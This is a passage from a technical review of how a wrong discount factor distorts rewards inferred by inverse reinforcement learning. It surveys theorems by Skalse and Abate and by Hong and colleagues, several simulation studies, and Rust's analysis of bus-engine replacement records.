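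Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used a stricter test, which counts two rewards as different unless they have exactly the same optimal policies. They proved that a wrong discount factor fails this test too, but presumed that two close discount factors would lead to similar policies and left the question for later work. The 2024 theorem shows that no such guarantee holds across all rewards. For any given demonstrator, however, the presumption is right if the learner returns R_L, because the artifact in R_L disappears as the gap between the discount factors closes. The theorem's large errors come from learners that return a reward with far more shaping than is needed to fit the data. A learner biased toward small rewards would return something like the reward in the third row of the table, which gives the right preference at 0.99.

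Other assumptions also fail this demanding test. Skalse and Abate prove the same result for an error in the transition probabilities, however small, and show that neither of the two noisy models is robust to even a tiny error in the observed policy. A nearly indifferent demonstrator behaves almost at random, so a tiny change in the observed choices can reverse the inferred preference. More data will shrink an error in the observed policy but will not bring γ_L closer to γ_E.

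Under the noisily optimal model, an error in the noise level β does no harm, because the learner compensates by rescaling the whole reward. Rescaling cannot compensate in the same way for a wrong discount factor, which affects late rewards more than early ones. Researchers rarely know γ_E, and Skalse and Abate note that studies of how fast people discount the future have produced a fairly wide range of estimates.

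### Hyperbolic discounting and cutoffs

Many psychologists think that people discount hyperbolically, giving a reward t steps away a weight of 1/(1 + kt) for some constant k. Skalse and Abate extended their analysis to this and every other discount function, including a fixed cutoff. In their example, a person can buy a gym membership (a reward of −1), then exercise (−16), and then enjoy the benefit (30). With k = 1, the whole plan is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1 at the start, so the person wants to join and exercise. After joining, exercise is worth −16 + 15 = −1, so the person would rather go home.

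The person's behaviour depends on how they deal with this conflict. A resolute agent keeps to the original plan and exercises. A naive agent makes a new plan at every step without expecting to abandon it, so it joins the gym but then goes home instead of exercising. A sophisticated agent foresees that it would go home, so it never joins. A learner that uses a cutoff and replans after every action assumes a naive demonstrator.

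For naive and sophisticated agents with noisy choices, Skalse and Abate prove that behaviour determines the reward only up to a version of potential shaping suited to the agent's discount function. In the gym example, suppose an analyst correctly assumes that the person is naive and discounts hyperbolically with k = 1. Subtracting 30 from the reward for each option at the gym and adding 15 to the reward for joining doesn't change the person's behaviour, because the person gives half weight to rewards one step away, so the two changes cancel. Now suppose an adviser plans more patiently for the person, with an exponential discount factor of 0.9. Under the true reward, joining and exercising is worth 8.9, so the adviser recommends it. Under the altered reward, the same plan is worth −3.1, so the adviser recommends staying at home, and the analyst can't tell from the person's behaviour which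 recommendation is right.

Skalse and Abate prove that this ambiguity arises in nearly every task that must end, if the two discount functions give different weights to a reward one step away. Every reward then has a counterpart that produces the same behaviour under one function and different behaviour under the other. This result covers a learner that counts all rewards before its cutoff in full when the demonstrator discounts by 0.99 per step. For a learner that discounts correctly up to its cutoff, and so gives the next step the right weight, they prove only that the ambiguity arises in some environments, provided that the task can outlast the cutoff.

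These theorems concern what an analyst can infer from behaviour when the demonstrator's discount function is known. Skalse and Abate leave it to later work to determine how large a learner's error is if it assumes the wrong function.

### Why a perfect fit gives no warning

An analyst might hope that a wrong discount factor would at least make the demonstrations hard to explain. A formula that Metelli and colleagues derived for a known discount factor, and that Xu and colleagues extended to unknown ones, rules this out when the reward can take any form. If the demonstrator is exactly optimal, the rewards that explain the behaviour at γ_L are exactly those of the form

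R(s,a) = V(s) − γ_L E[V(s′)] − ζ(s,a).

Here V can be any function of the state. The penalty ζ is zero for the actions the demonstrator takes, and zero or positive for all others. Adding γ_L E[V(s′)] to both sides shows why the formula works. Every action the demonstrator takes is worth V(s), and no other action is worth more.

The formula holds for any γ_L between 0 and 1. If V is zero and every penalty is 1, the reward is 0 for whatever the demonstrator did and −1 for anything else, which explains the behaviour perfectly at every discount factor. If V is V_E and each penalty is what the demonstrator would lose by taking that action, the reward is R_L. For noisily optimal demonstrators, the formula from Cao and colleagues in the previous section also fits perfectly at every discount factor.

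High policy agreement is therefore no evidence that the discount factor is right. Testing the learner on unseen demonstrations from the same environment doesn't help either, because R_L predicts the demonstrator's choices in every state. Xu and colleagues restrict the rewards in their analysis because any policy could be optimal under some arbitrary reward, and their error bound applies to the performance of the learner's policy, not the accuracy of its reward. But a learner with a few fixed features may be unable to explain the behaviour at the wrong discount factor, as with the student whose degree keeps getting closer, and the poor fit is then a sign that something is wrong.

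### A bound on the error when the data single out one reward

In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan study rewards with a limited number of unknown parameters, such as feature weights. They first show that a more accurate behavioural model does not always lead to a more accurate reward. For any data set with continuous actions, they construct a demonstrator who behaves almost exactly as the learner assumes but whose true parameters are very far from the inferred ones. The construction is contrived, because the demonstrator is slightly biased towards the very actions that happen to appear in the data, and they consider such a case unlikely in practice.

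Their more encouraging theorem requires strong log-concavity. For a single reward weight w, this means that when the log-probability the model gives to an action is plotted against w, the slope of the curve falls everywhere at a rate of at least some positive number c. Once raising w has made an action less likely, raising it further can never make that action more likely again.

With plenty of data, the theorem follows from a short argument. The learner's average log-probability for the recorded actions forms a single hill, and the learner picks the weight at the top, w_L. Because the hill bends at a rate of at least c, it is lower at the true weight w_E by at least (c/2)(w_L − w_E)². But the drop cannot be larger than D, the divergence between the demonstrator's actual choice probabilities and the ones that the learner's model would predict from the true weight. (D is the Kullback–Leibler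 divergence, a standard measure of how badly one set of probabilities predicts another.) Therefore

(w_L − w_E)² ≤ 2D/c.

A learner can't calculate D, because that requires the true weight. D can be large even when the fit is perfect, since the fit depends on the model's predictions at w_L and not at w_E.

For a wrong discount factor, Hong and colleagues prove that D is at most

2·|A|·R_max·|γ_L − γ_E| / ((1 − γ_L)(1 − γ_E)),

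where |A| is the number of actions and R_max is the largest possible reward. The bound falls to zero as the two discount factors approach each other, so there is no sudden jump of the kind in Skalse and Abate's theorem. But at long horizons it is too loose to be of practical use. With five actions, rewards of at most 1 in size and discount factors of 0.9 and 0.99, it allows a D of 900, although the noisily optimal model at 0.9 never gives an action so low a probability that D could exceed about 22.

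A short horizon also makes c smaller. The weight of a payment 20 steps away affects the predictions of a learner with γ_L = 0.9 much less than those of a learner with γ_L = 0.99. At the same choice probabilities, c is about 45 times smaller for the first learner, so the bound on the squared error is looser by the same factor. The theorem is consistent with the calculation in the previous section, in which a learner inferred a weight of 13.5 for a payment whose true weight was 2.

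### Experiments with simulated and human biases

Hong and colleagues tested their theorem on three 8-by-4 gridworlds. The agent can walk to a distant goal or stop at a nearer waypoint with a reward of 1. It has to avoid lava on the way, and 30 per cent of its moves go in an unintended direction. The learner has to infer the goal's reward, which is 3, from 64 candidate values between 1 and 4. It assumes a noisily optimal demonstrator with a discount factor of 0.98, but the simulated demonstrators have lower ones. Lower discount factors make the demonstrators favour the waypoint more, and the learner's estimate of the goal's reward gets worse. In all three gridworlds, the error grew gradually with the divergence between the assumed and simulated demonstrators, and small divergences led to small errors.

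The learner in these experiments is more patient than the demonstrator, whereas a learner that shortens its planning to save time is less patient. It also has only one unknown number to infer, since the waypoint's reward is fixed at its true value. It therefore cannot add shaping or use another feature to explain the demonstrator's behaviour.

The other experiments in the paper concern different biases. In Lunar Lander, a game where players steer a spacecraft onto a landing pad, the learner had to infer the pad's position from the player's actions. Some simulated players misjudged the power of their engines, and others had not finished learning the game. Hong and colleagues also recorded ten people, who tended to crash because they didn't allow properly for gravity. They trained a program to imitate these people and gradually changed the learner's model from a near-optimal player to the imitation.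 The learner inferred the pad's position more accurately as its model became more human. This is encouraging for work on better models of people, but Hong and colleagues did not vary how far ahead the players or the learner planned.

Hong and colleagues also give a case where log-concavity fails. In a 3-by-3 grid, going up from the centre is the best move if the unknown reward is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not if it is between 4 and 6. The probability of going up therefore has two peaks, and observing this move doesn't show which range is right. They warn that someone who relies on the bound without checking its conditions could unknowingly make a catastrophically bad inference.

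### Which result applies to a given learner

Skalse and Abate make three objections to this work. First, the squared difference between two rewards is a poor measure of how much they disagree, for the same reasons that led Skalse and Abate to use STARC. Second, in most real problems, more than one reward achieves the best fit to the data. Third, nobody has established when the strong log-concavity condition usually holds.

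The first two objections are strong when the learner can infer any reward, for example with a large neural network. They are weaker when it infers only a few weights on a fixed scale. If one weight is the value of a minute of travel time and another is the value of a pound, the numerical error in each is meaningful, and varied data may well determine both. The objection to log-concavity applies in both cases, because the failure in the 3-by-3 grid involves only one unknown number.

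Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the possible rewards could remove their worst cases. In their 2023 paper, they give the example of reward functions that reward a single move and give nothing for any other. They say the discount factor no longer affects which policies are optimal under this restriction. That is true if each action's outcome is predictable, but otherwise a patient agent may take a slow, safe route to the reward while an impatient one risks a shortcut that may fail. In the 2024 paper, they suggest choosing a set of likely rewards, such as simple ones. If the model is robust within that set, and the set contains the true reward with 95 per cent probability, then the learner's error stays within the tolerance with at least that probability. It is difficult to find a restriction that excludes the harmful rewards without excluding the true one.

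Limits on the size of rewards can help too. In the detour example, if the analyst knows that every reward is between −5 and 5, the reward for leaving the middle state can't fall below −5, so Φ there is at most 7. The reversal at 0.99 needs a Φ of about 13, so the limit rules it out. With a γ_L of 0.989, the reversal would need about 980. A nearly correct discount factor therefore helps under such a limit, unlike in the unrestricted theorem.

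For a learner with fixed features, the main check is whether some combination of the features amounts to potential shaping. If none does, the unlimited errors of the worst-case theorem can't arise in this way, although the learner can still overstate distant rewards or credit something that comes before them. Even two features that look harmless can combine into shaping. Suppose a navigation program has one feature for the kilometres gained in each step and another for the kilometres still to go. Adding x to the first weight and 0.1x to the second is potential shaping at γ_L = 0.9, with Φ equal to −x times the remaining distance. No record of trips can then determine x, and Hong and colleagues' bound also fails, because the hill is flat in that direction and c is zero. At a discount factor of 0.99, the same addition is a real reward of 0.09x per step for every kilometre still to go, and a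 planner with a large enough x would stay away from its destination.

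## Simulations in which the true reward is known

In a simulation, researchers choose the demonstrator's reward and discount factor, so they can compare the inferred reward with the true one. Most simulation studies instead compare the learner's behaviour with the demonstrator's. A learner can do better on that measure if it plans less far ahead than the demonstrator.

### Fewer copying errors with a smaller discount factor

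Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu tested this in four kinds of grid task, with an expert whose discount factor is 0.99. The agent has nine actions in every cell and a 10 per cent chance of moving at random. Two tasks reward only goal cells, each worth 1. One has four goals in a 10-by-10 grid, and the other has six in a 15-by-15 grid. The remaining two tasks scatter coloured objects over the grid. In one, an object's cell is worth 3 or 1 depending on its outer colour. In the other, a cell is worth 1 if it is close to objects of both colours, and −1 if it is close only to an object of the second colour.

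The simulations used ten random environments for each task and tested two algorithms. Linear-programming IRL gives every state its own reward and looks for rewards that make the expert's recorded actions beat the alternatives by a wide margin. Maximum-entropy IRL infers one weight per feature. The tests of maximum-entropy IRL varied a horizon cutoff instead of a discount factor, up to the true horizon of 20 steps.

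To choose a discount factor, they set aside 20 per cent of the recorded state-action pairs and drew 20 candidate values at random between 0 and 0.99. They inferred a reward with each candidate from the other 80 per cent of the data, then kept the candidate whose policy made the fewest errors on the pairs they had set aside. An error is a state in which the learner's policy picks a different action from the expert's. As a check, they also ran an unrealistic version that trained on all the data and chose the discount factor using every state in the grid, but it did hardly any better.

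The best discount factor was below 0.99 in all four tasks, and the best cutoff was below 20 steps, whatever the amount of data. With few demonstrations, errors fell as the discount factor rose to a moderate value, then climbed sharply as it rose further. Every candidate was below 0.99, so the search had to choose a lower value, but the values it chose led to clearly fewer errors than 0.99 did.

The best value also depended on the amount of data. It was high with very few demonstrations, dropped steeply as Xu and colleagues added more, and then rose slowly. They suggest that a learner with almost no data gains most from planning far ahead, because this extends the few observed actions to nearby cells. With somewhat more data, overfitting becomes the main risk, and that risk shrinks when data is plentiful.

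The maximum-entropy results are harder to interpret because the demonstrations changed along with the horizon. Xu and colleagues kept the total number of recorded states fixed, but made each demonstration as long as the learner's horizon and started it in a random cell. With 100 recorded states, a learner with a 5-step horizon gets 20 demonstrations, while one with a 20-step horizon gets five. The more varied starting points may explain part of the shorter-horizon learner's advantage.

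### Estimation error and planning error

Xu and colleagues explain the result with a bound on how much true value is lost by following the learner's policy instead of the expert's. Let N be the number of recorded state-action pairs, |S| the number of states, R_max the largest possible reward and |Π| the number of policies that are optimal for some reward at the learner's discount factor. Slightly rearranged, their theorem is that with probability at least 1 − δ, the loss is at most

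2R_max/(1 − γ_L)² · √(log(|S||Π|/2δ)/(2N)) + R_max·(1/(1 − γ_E) − 1/(1 − γ_L)).

The first term is the estimation error, which comes from having too little data. It grows with γ_L because 1/(1 − γ_L)² grows and, they argue, because |Π| also grows, which makes overfitting more likely. The second term is the planning error, R_max times the difference between the two planning horizons. It shrinks to zero as γ_L approaches γ_E. The sum can therefore be smallest at an intermediate discount factor.

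The bound is too loose to show how large the benefit is. With 100 states, 100 recorded pairs, 95 per cent confidence and |Π| set to 1, its most favourable value, the two terms at γ_L = 0.9 are 37 and 90 times R_max. No policy can lose more than 100 times R_max, so a bound of 127 times R_max rules nothing out. At γ_L = 0.99, the first term alone is about 3,700 times R_max. The bound also fails to predict the initial fall in the best discount factor. More data shrinks only the estimation error, so under the bound the best value should rise steadily.

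The proof also has problems. The estimation error in the theorem shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, but the derivation in the appendix gives a term that grows with √N. More seriously for reward inference, the proof assumes that, with complete data, the true reward can explain the expert's behaviour at any γ_L. Tessler and Mannor's two-step choice is a counterexample, because the true reward predicts the wrong action at a discount factor of 0.2. Xu and colleagues' reward estimation error therefore includes mistakes due to missing data but leaves out the mismatch artifact. They acknowledge that their analysis compares whole sets of possible rewards, and that the single reward an algorithm returns may be further from the truth.

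### Whether a larger discount factor allows more policies

The overfitting argument depends on |Π|, the number of available policies, growing with the discount factor. Xu and colleagues prove that any policy available at one discount factor is also available at every larger one. They put |Π| at exactly one when γ_L = 0 and show that in some environments it reaches at least |S|(|A| − 1)^(|S|−1) as γ_L approaches 1. With 100 states and nine actions, that is more than 10⁹¹.

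The count of one depends on an assumption that their definition does not state clearly. At γ_L = 0, the best policy takes the action with the highest immediate reward in each state. If ties are impossible, each reward function has exactly one such policy. But the learner chooses the reward function, and the earlier reward of 0 for the expert's actions and −1 for all others can make any of the 9¹⁰⁰ deterministic policies optimal. The count is correct only if the action with the highest immediate reward in every state is fixed before the learner sees any data. Such a learner could learn nothing at γ_L = 0, because it would have the same policy whatever the expert did.

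Even with this restriction, the number of policies does not grow gradually. If a policy is optimal for the reward R(s,a) at γ_E, it is also optimal at any γ_L above zero for

R(s,a) + (γ_E/γ_L − 1)·V_E(s).

Under this reward, the learner's value for each state is (γ_E/γ_L)·V_E. Multiplying the next state's value by γ_L gives γ_E·V_E(s′), which is what the demonstrator counts. The added term depends only on the current state, so it doesn't change the choice of action or which action has the highest immediate reward. The whole expression equals R_L plus potential shaping. Xu and colleagues use the same kind of addition to go from a smaller discount factor to a larger one, but it also works in the other direction. Every discount factor above zero therefore allows the same set of policies.

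This also holds when the reward depends only on the state, as in the linear-programming algorithm. The number of available policies therefore can't explain why that algorithm did better with a smaller discount factor, unless its other restrictions matter. The algorithm limits the size of each reward and requires the expert's action to be better than the alternatives by a minimum margin. With a small discount factor, it may be impossible to meet both conditions along a long path.

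The way the algorithm handles missing data may also explain why a smaller discount factor reduced copying errors. When it estimates the expert's future, it treats any state absent from the demonstrations as terminal, worth only its own reward. This mistake matters less when the discount factor is small, because later rewards then count for little. Xu and colleagues did not test the explanations separately, so their experiments do not establish why the errors fell.

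### A perfect copy with the wrong reward

The same formula shows how wrong an inferred reward can be even when the learner copies the expert perfectly. Suppose a 10-by-10 grid with no random moves has one goal, which gives a reward of 1 at every step the agent spends there. The expert, with a discount factor of 0.99, walks to the goal and stays. A learner with a discount factor of 0.5 can copy the expert perfectly by adding 0.98·V_E(s) to the true reward of each cell. The table rescales this reward to be 1 at the goal and 0 at the furthest cell, which does not affect the policy.

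| Steps from the goal | True reward | Reward that copies the expert perfectly at γ_L = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.79 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.39 |
| 9 | 0 | 0 |

The expert cares only about the goal, but the inferred reward for a cell next to the goal is almost as high. This learner would get a perfect score on the measure that Xu and colleagues used. Their results are therefore good evidence for using a shorter horizon in imitation, but they don't show whether the inferred rewards that produced the best imitation were accurate.

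### Planning a few steps at a time

Two earlier algorithms used short cutoffs mainly to make IRL practical in large problems. MacGlashan and Littman published the earlier one in 2015. Each round of their algorithm has four steps:

1. Starting from each recorded state, follow every possible sequence of actions for h steps and assign a value of zero to whatever lies beyond.
2. Work backwards to find the value of each action now. At each state on the way, average the action values according to how likely the demonstrator is to take each action. (Taking the highest value instead would make the result change abruptly as the weights change.)
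3. Convert the action values into choice probabilities with the noisily optimal model.
4. Work out how each reward weight affects the probabilities of the recorded actions, and move all the weights slightly in the direction that makes the record more likely.

The experiments ran for ten or fifteen rounds, depending on the task. For h = 0, the method skipped planning and fitted separate weights for each action, which amounts to direct imitation.

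They set the demonstrator's reward in only one of their three tasks, the navigation task. The demonstrator gained 1 for reaching a blue cell and lost 10 for entering a red, green or purple one. After learning from four recorded routes, the program had to reach the goal from two new starting points and, in a third test, to find a goal that had moved.

| Learner's horizon | Obstacles hit from the first new start | Obstacles hit from the second new start | Obstacles hit with the goal moved |
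|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Did not reach the goal | Did not reach the goal | Did not reach the goal |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 45 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Planning one step ahead was enough to reach the goal every time. But the penalty for an obstacle is ten times the reward for the goal, so every route found with a horizon of 1 or 6 had a negative value under the expert's reward. The short-horizon learners also had features for the distance to the nearest cell of each colour, which the 45-step learner lacked, so the learners differed in more than their horizon.

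The distance features let the short-sighted learners reward progress towards the goal. MacGlashan and Littman plotted the reward that the 6-step learner inferred and found that it looked more like the expert's value function than the expert's reward. The true reward jumps from cell to cell, whereas the inferred one slopes smoothly towards the goal. R_L predicts this pattern. They compared the plots by eye for a single environment and did not calculate how far the inferred reward was from the true one.

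In their second task, a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. One author recorded an unhelpful demonstration in which the car started at the top of the back slope and drove straight out of the valley. A learner with a one-step horizon inferred a reward for being on the back slope at low speed, because the demonstration was slowest there. With this reward, the car backed up the slope before accelerating and escaped in 147 steps. Both direct imitation methods failed. The driver presumably wanted to leave the valley rather than be on the back slope, so the one-step learner succeeded with a reward that misdescribes what the driver wanted.

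In their third task, landing a spacecraft, the program needed 242 steps to land from a difficult starting point when the horizon was 1 and 72 when it was 5. The longer horizon raised training time from 1.67 seconds to 29.5.

Xu, Gao and Hsu extended the approach to continuous control in 2022. Their algorithm infers a cost (a reward with the sign reversed), represented by a small neural network. At each step of a simulated run, it randomly varies its current plan for the next K actions many times and tests each variation in a simulator. It gives exponentially more weight to plans with lower inferred cost. It then adjusts the network to lower the cost of states that the expert visited in the corresponding K steps and raise the cost of states visited by its own most heavily weighted plans. It takes the weighted average of the plans, carries out the first action and moves the window forward by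 one step.

The experiments varied K in a task where a one-legged robot hops for 1,000 steps. The expert was a trained program that scored about 3,220 under the true cost.

| Learner's horizon (K) | Final score | Simulated steps needed to pass 3,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,100 | Never passed |
| 20 | 3,072 | Under 1 million |
| 100 | 3,083 | Over 10 million |

Planning 20 steps ahead was enough to reach 95 per cent of the expert's score, and planning 100 steps ahead added almost nothing. The true cost was used only to score the resulting behaviour, so these figures don't measure how accurate the inferred cost was.

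Another experiment by Xu, Gao and Hsu comes closer to testing the inferred cost function itself. They inferred the cost without noise in the robot's controls, added strong noise, and computed a new policy from the same cost. The hopping robot then scored 67 per cent of what the expert had scored without noise, while an expert facing the same noise scored 90 per cent. The inferred cost was therefore still useful, though some of its value was lost. This experiment changes the environment and does not isolate the effect of the horizon. They warn that planning over short stretches may tie the inferred cost to the planner that produced it, and they leave tests with other planners to later work.

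### Imitation from a fixed data set

A short horizon can also protect a learner from errors in its model of the environment. *Offline Imitation Learning by Controlling the Effective Planning Horizon* (Ahn, Shim and Lee, 2024) studies learners that cannot interact with the environment. They have a few expert demonstrations and a larger set of mostly worse behaviour, from which they must also learn how actions change the environment. The paper's error bound includes a planning error that shrinks as γ_L approaches the discount factor used for scoring. Another term grows with γ_L and with the error in the estimated transitions, because these errors accumulate over more steps in a longer plan. Unlike the overfitting argument in the grid tasks, this argument does not depend on the number of available policies.

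Lowering the discount factor in two existing algorithms nevertheless made them worse. Ahn and colleagues traced this to the algorithms discounting the learner's later visits to states while giving all of the expert's recorded visits equal weight. In a three-state example, the expert takes one of two actions 60 per cent of the time, and the learner recovers that figure only if its discount factor is 0.5. To reduce this mismatch, Ahn and colleagues start the learner's simulated runs from states throughout the data set, so that the discounted visits match the expert's recorded visits more closely.

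With this correction, the algorithm worked well over a wide range of discount factors. To test whether a smaller discount factor helped, they reduced the data to 40 expert and 80 random trajectories, plus a single labelled expert demonstration. The best discount factor was below 0.99 for three of the four simulated robots, though they ran each setting only three times. They also ran small, randomly generated problems 1,000 times. Smaller discount factors again did best, and larger ones did better as the data grew.

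These experiments measure the true return of the learner's policy. The algorithm's internal reward measures how much more often a state and action appear in the expert's data than in the whole data set. This reward helps the algorithm copy the expert and is not meant to estimate what the expert values.

### Simulations that measured the inferred reward

Two studies compared inferred rewards with true ones. One is the gridworld study from the previous section, in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan calculated exactly how often the short-sighted demonstrator would visit each state, rather than estimating this from sampled demonstrations, so a shortage of data caused none of the error in the goal's inferred reward.

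Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, measured how much probability a learner assigned to the true reward after watching a biased demonstrator. They generated 20 random environments with ten states and two actions each, and allowed 64 possible rewards. Some demonstrators had a low discount factor, and others planned only a few steps ahead. The learner calculated its beliefs exactly, so a poor result could not come from a failed search for the best reward.

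Treating biased demonstrators as noisily optimal could be worse than ignoring their behaviour and keeping the initial beliefs. In one example, a demonstrator in a small grid plans at most four steps ahead and walks to a nearby reward because a larger one is out of range. A learner that assumes long-range planning infers that the nearby reward is worth nearly as much as the distant one.

Learners with an approximately correct model of the demonstrator did much better than those that assumed noisy optimality. They still did better when the demonstrator had a low discount factor and the learner assumed a short cutoff, or the reverse. In many cases, it was enough to know the type of bias without knowing its exact strength. An analyst who suspects that a demonstrator is short-sighted therefore has good reason to allow for this, even if the true discount factor is unknown.

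Chan and colleagues also simulated a driver merging between two cars, and gave the learner the driver's planning horizon. They compared the inferred weights with the true ones by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of weights are in the same proportions and 0 when they are unrelated. They also measured the return from driving with the inferred weights.

| Driver's planning horizon | Similarity of inferred to true weights | Normalised return |
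|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | 0.999 | 0.939 |
| 5 steps | 0.940 | 0.981 |
| 7 steps | 0.350 | 0.856 |

The driver with the longest horizon merged much the same way whatever the weights were, so the behaviour revealed little about them. Even so, the badly inferred weights gave a return of 0.856. The nearly perfect weights gave a lower return than the slightly less accurate ones in the second row. These runs have no horizon mismatch, but they confirm by direct measurement that return is a poor guide to whether reward weights are right. That weakens any inference about weights from the scores in the hopping-robot and offline imitation studies.

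### The experiment that would settle the size of the artifact

In both of these studies, the demonstrator is more short-sighted than the learner. Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu simulated the opposite case but counted wrong actions, and MacGlashan and Littman only plotted a reward. None of these studies reports how the inferred weights change as the learner's horizon shrinks.

A direct test would give the demonstrator a discount factor of 0.99 and a reward with a few known weights. The learner would be told one of these weights, to fix the scale, and given the demonstrator's exact choice probabilities, to remove error from scarce data. The researcher would then lower the learner's discount factor, γ_L, in stages and record the policy agreement and each inferred weight as a multiple of its true value. Separate runs would use horizon cutoffs, with and without a tail value. The researcher would then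 plan with each inferred reward at a discount factor of 0.99, and again in an environment with different delays, to measure how much the errors matter outside the original task.

Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu have published their code, and their experiments produce an inferred reward for every discount factor they tried. Researchers could compare these with the true rewards, for instance by the STARC distance at a discount factor of 0.99, without collecting new demonstrations. In the task with coloured objects, an object of one outer colour is worth three times as much as an object of the other, so a simple check is whether a learner that copies the expert well at a low discount factor also recovers that ratio.

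## Field data fitted at more than one discount factor

The true reward behind real decisions is unknown, but an analyst can fit the same decisions at two discount factors and compare the inferred weights. Rust (1987) did this in *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*, which introduced the nested algorithm described earlier. The demonstrator was Harold Zurcher, who ran maintenance for the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin, and decided each month which engines to replace. Rust's two fits use the same records and features, so any difference between their weights comes from the discount factor.

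### One manager, two sets of costs

Zurcher gave Rust about ten years of monthly records. A worn engine costs more to run and is more likely to break down and annoy passengers, while a rebuilt one costs thousands of dollars at once. Rust describes each engine by the mileage since its last replacement, counted in steps of 5,000 miles. If an engine has done x steps, the manager's reward for the month is

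−0.001·θ·x if he keeps the engine, and −RC if he replaces it.

Here θ is the operating-cost weight and RC is the replacement cost. Replacing the engine resets x to zero. Each option also gets a private shock, such as a full workshop or a driver's report that the bus is running smoothly, so this is a noisily optimal model. Rust fixes the size of the shocks, which puts θ and RC in the same units.

The clearest comparison comes from Rust's group 4, which consists of 37 buses from 1975. The data contain 4,292 monthly observations and 33 engine replacements, made at an average of 257,000 miles.

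| | Fit at γ = 0.9999 | Fit at γ = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement cost, RC | 10.075 | 7.636 |
| Operating-cost weight, θ | 2.293 | 71.513 |
| Ratio of RC to θ | 4.39 | 0.107 |
| Log-likelihood | −3304.2 | −3306.0 |

With γ = 0, the learner counts only the current month's costs. Its operating-cost weight is 31 times as large as the far-sighted learner's, and its replacement cost is 24 per cent lower. The weight it infers that Zurcher places on operating costs, relative to replacement cost, is therefore 41 times as large. For the newer buses in groups 1 to 3, it is 32 times as large.

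Rust converts the far-sighted weights into dollars using the actual cost of replacing a group 4 engine, $7,513. Monthly operating costs then rise by about $1.70 for every 5,000 miles. The same conversion at γ = 0 gives about $70. At that rate, an engine with 300,000 miles on it would cost about $4,200 a month more to run than a new one, compared with about $100 under the far-sighted weights. Replacing it would save enough in two months to pay for the new engine. Rust calls such a steep rise implausible.

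The steady-stream rule explains the direction of the change but greatly overstates its size. If a new engine saved the same amount every month forever, a learner with γ = 0 would have to inflate the operating-cost weight by a factor of 10,000. But the savings last only until Zurcher would have replaced the old engine anyway. An extra 5,000 miles on an engine adds the same small cost each month until the next replacement, and the learner with γ = 0 counts only one of the months that a far-sighted learner counts. The factor of 31 is therefore roughly the number of months a far-sighted manager would expect to keep running a well-worn engine.

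The manager pays the replacement cost at once, so the rule predicts that its estimate will be the same at any discount factor. Rust explains that the estimate changed because a higher replacement cost and a lower discount factor both make a manager put off replacing engines. When the learner lowers the discount factor, a lower estimate of the replacement cost partly offsets this effect.

### Why the fit hardly changes

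The log-likelihood is the logarithm of the probability that a fitted model assigns to the whole record. The two fits differ by 1.87 in log-likelihood, so the far-sighted model makes the record about 6.5 times as probable, an average advantage of 0.04 per cent for each of the 4,292 observations. Rust's test gives p = 0.053, so if Zurcher had looked only one month ahead, a gap at least this large would have appeared by chance about one time in 19.

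Small details of the data can matter when the evidence is this weak. Ferrall (2021), in the working paper *Was Harold Zurcher Myopic After All?*, rebuilt the group 4 data from the original files and found ten monthly mileage changes that Rust appeared to have coded differently. With the rebuilt data, p rose to 0.078. Ferrall then resolved some of the discrepancies between the versions of the data, and the published article, *Was Harold Zurcher myopic after all?* (2023), supersedes that figure. It replicates all 12 of Rust's original estimates and his six main tests of short-sightedness, with p-values essentially the same as Rust's.

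Rust's other buses provide more evidence against γ = 0. The test gives p = 0.029 for groups 1 to 3 and p < 0.001 for all four groups pooled. The pooled test assumes that every group has the same costs, which Rust's own analysis strongly rejects. If each group has its own costs but Zurcher has a single discount factor, adding the two separate test statistics gives p ≈ 0.004. If operating costs rise linearly with mileage, Zurcher probably looked more than a month ahead.

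That condition matters because Rust also tried other cost curves. The table shows how much better the far-sighted model fits group 4 with each one.

| Assumed relation between operating cost and mileage | Advantage of γ = 0.9999 in log-likelihood |
|---|---|
| Hyperbolic, rising very steeply near 450,000 miles | 8.60 |
| Straight line | 1.87 |
| Square root | 0.75 |
| Quadratic | 0.37 |
| Cubic | 0.10 |
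| Any curve at all | 0.00 |

A more flexible cost curve can better compensate for the future that the one-month model leaves out. With a cubic curve and all four groups pooled, the one-month model fits slightly better than the model with the higher discount factor. When the curve can take any shape, both discount factors fit equally well, as the formulas for unrestricted rewards predict. Rust could not estimate γ precisely even with a straight-line cost curve. The data can therefore show how strongly the inferred costs depend on γ, but the choice between the two values depends largely on what the analyst assumes about costs.

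The two models disagree most about very worn engines. At 450,000 miles, the far-sighted model predicts that Zurcher replaces about 7 per cent of engines a month, and the one-month model predicts over 20 per cent. Few buses in the records had gone beyond 300,000 miles, so Rust could not use the data to choose between these predictions. He asked Zurcher which replacement curve best represented his practice, and Zurcher chose those that level off at 7 or 8 per cent. Zurcher also said that maintenance costs rise very slowly with mileage. A manager's description of his own habits is imperfect evidence, but it doesn't depend on the fit, and it agrees with the far-sighted model on both points.

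The two models also predict different responses to a change in engine prices. At the actual price of parts, $4,343, they predict the same number of replacements, because Rust fitted both to decisions made at about that price. The one-month model predicts more replacements than the far-sighted one at lower prices and fewer at higher prices. A far-sighted manager knows that putting off an expensive replacement only delays the bill, whereas a manager who looks only one month ahead treats the money as saved. Engine prices barely changed during the years Rust studied, so the records contained almost no information about which prediction was right.

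### How fast the weights move

Fits at two extreme discount factors don't show how the weights change in between, and refitting a large model can take days or weeks. *Sensitivity Analysis for Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Lau, 2024) shows how to calculate how fast each weight changes with the discount factor, using only the fit the analyst already has.

Suppose there is one weight, w, and ℓ(w, γ) is the log-likelihood. The best weight is at the top of a hill, where the slope of ℓ with respect to w is zero. A small change in γ tilts the hill, and w has to move until the slope is zero again. This gives

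dw/dγ = −(∂²ℓ/∂w∂γ) / (∂²ℓ/∂w²).

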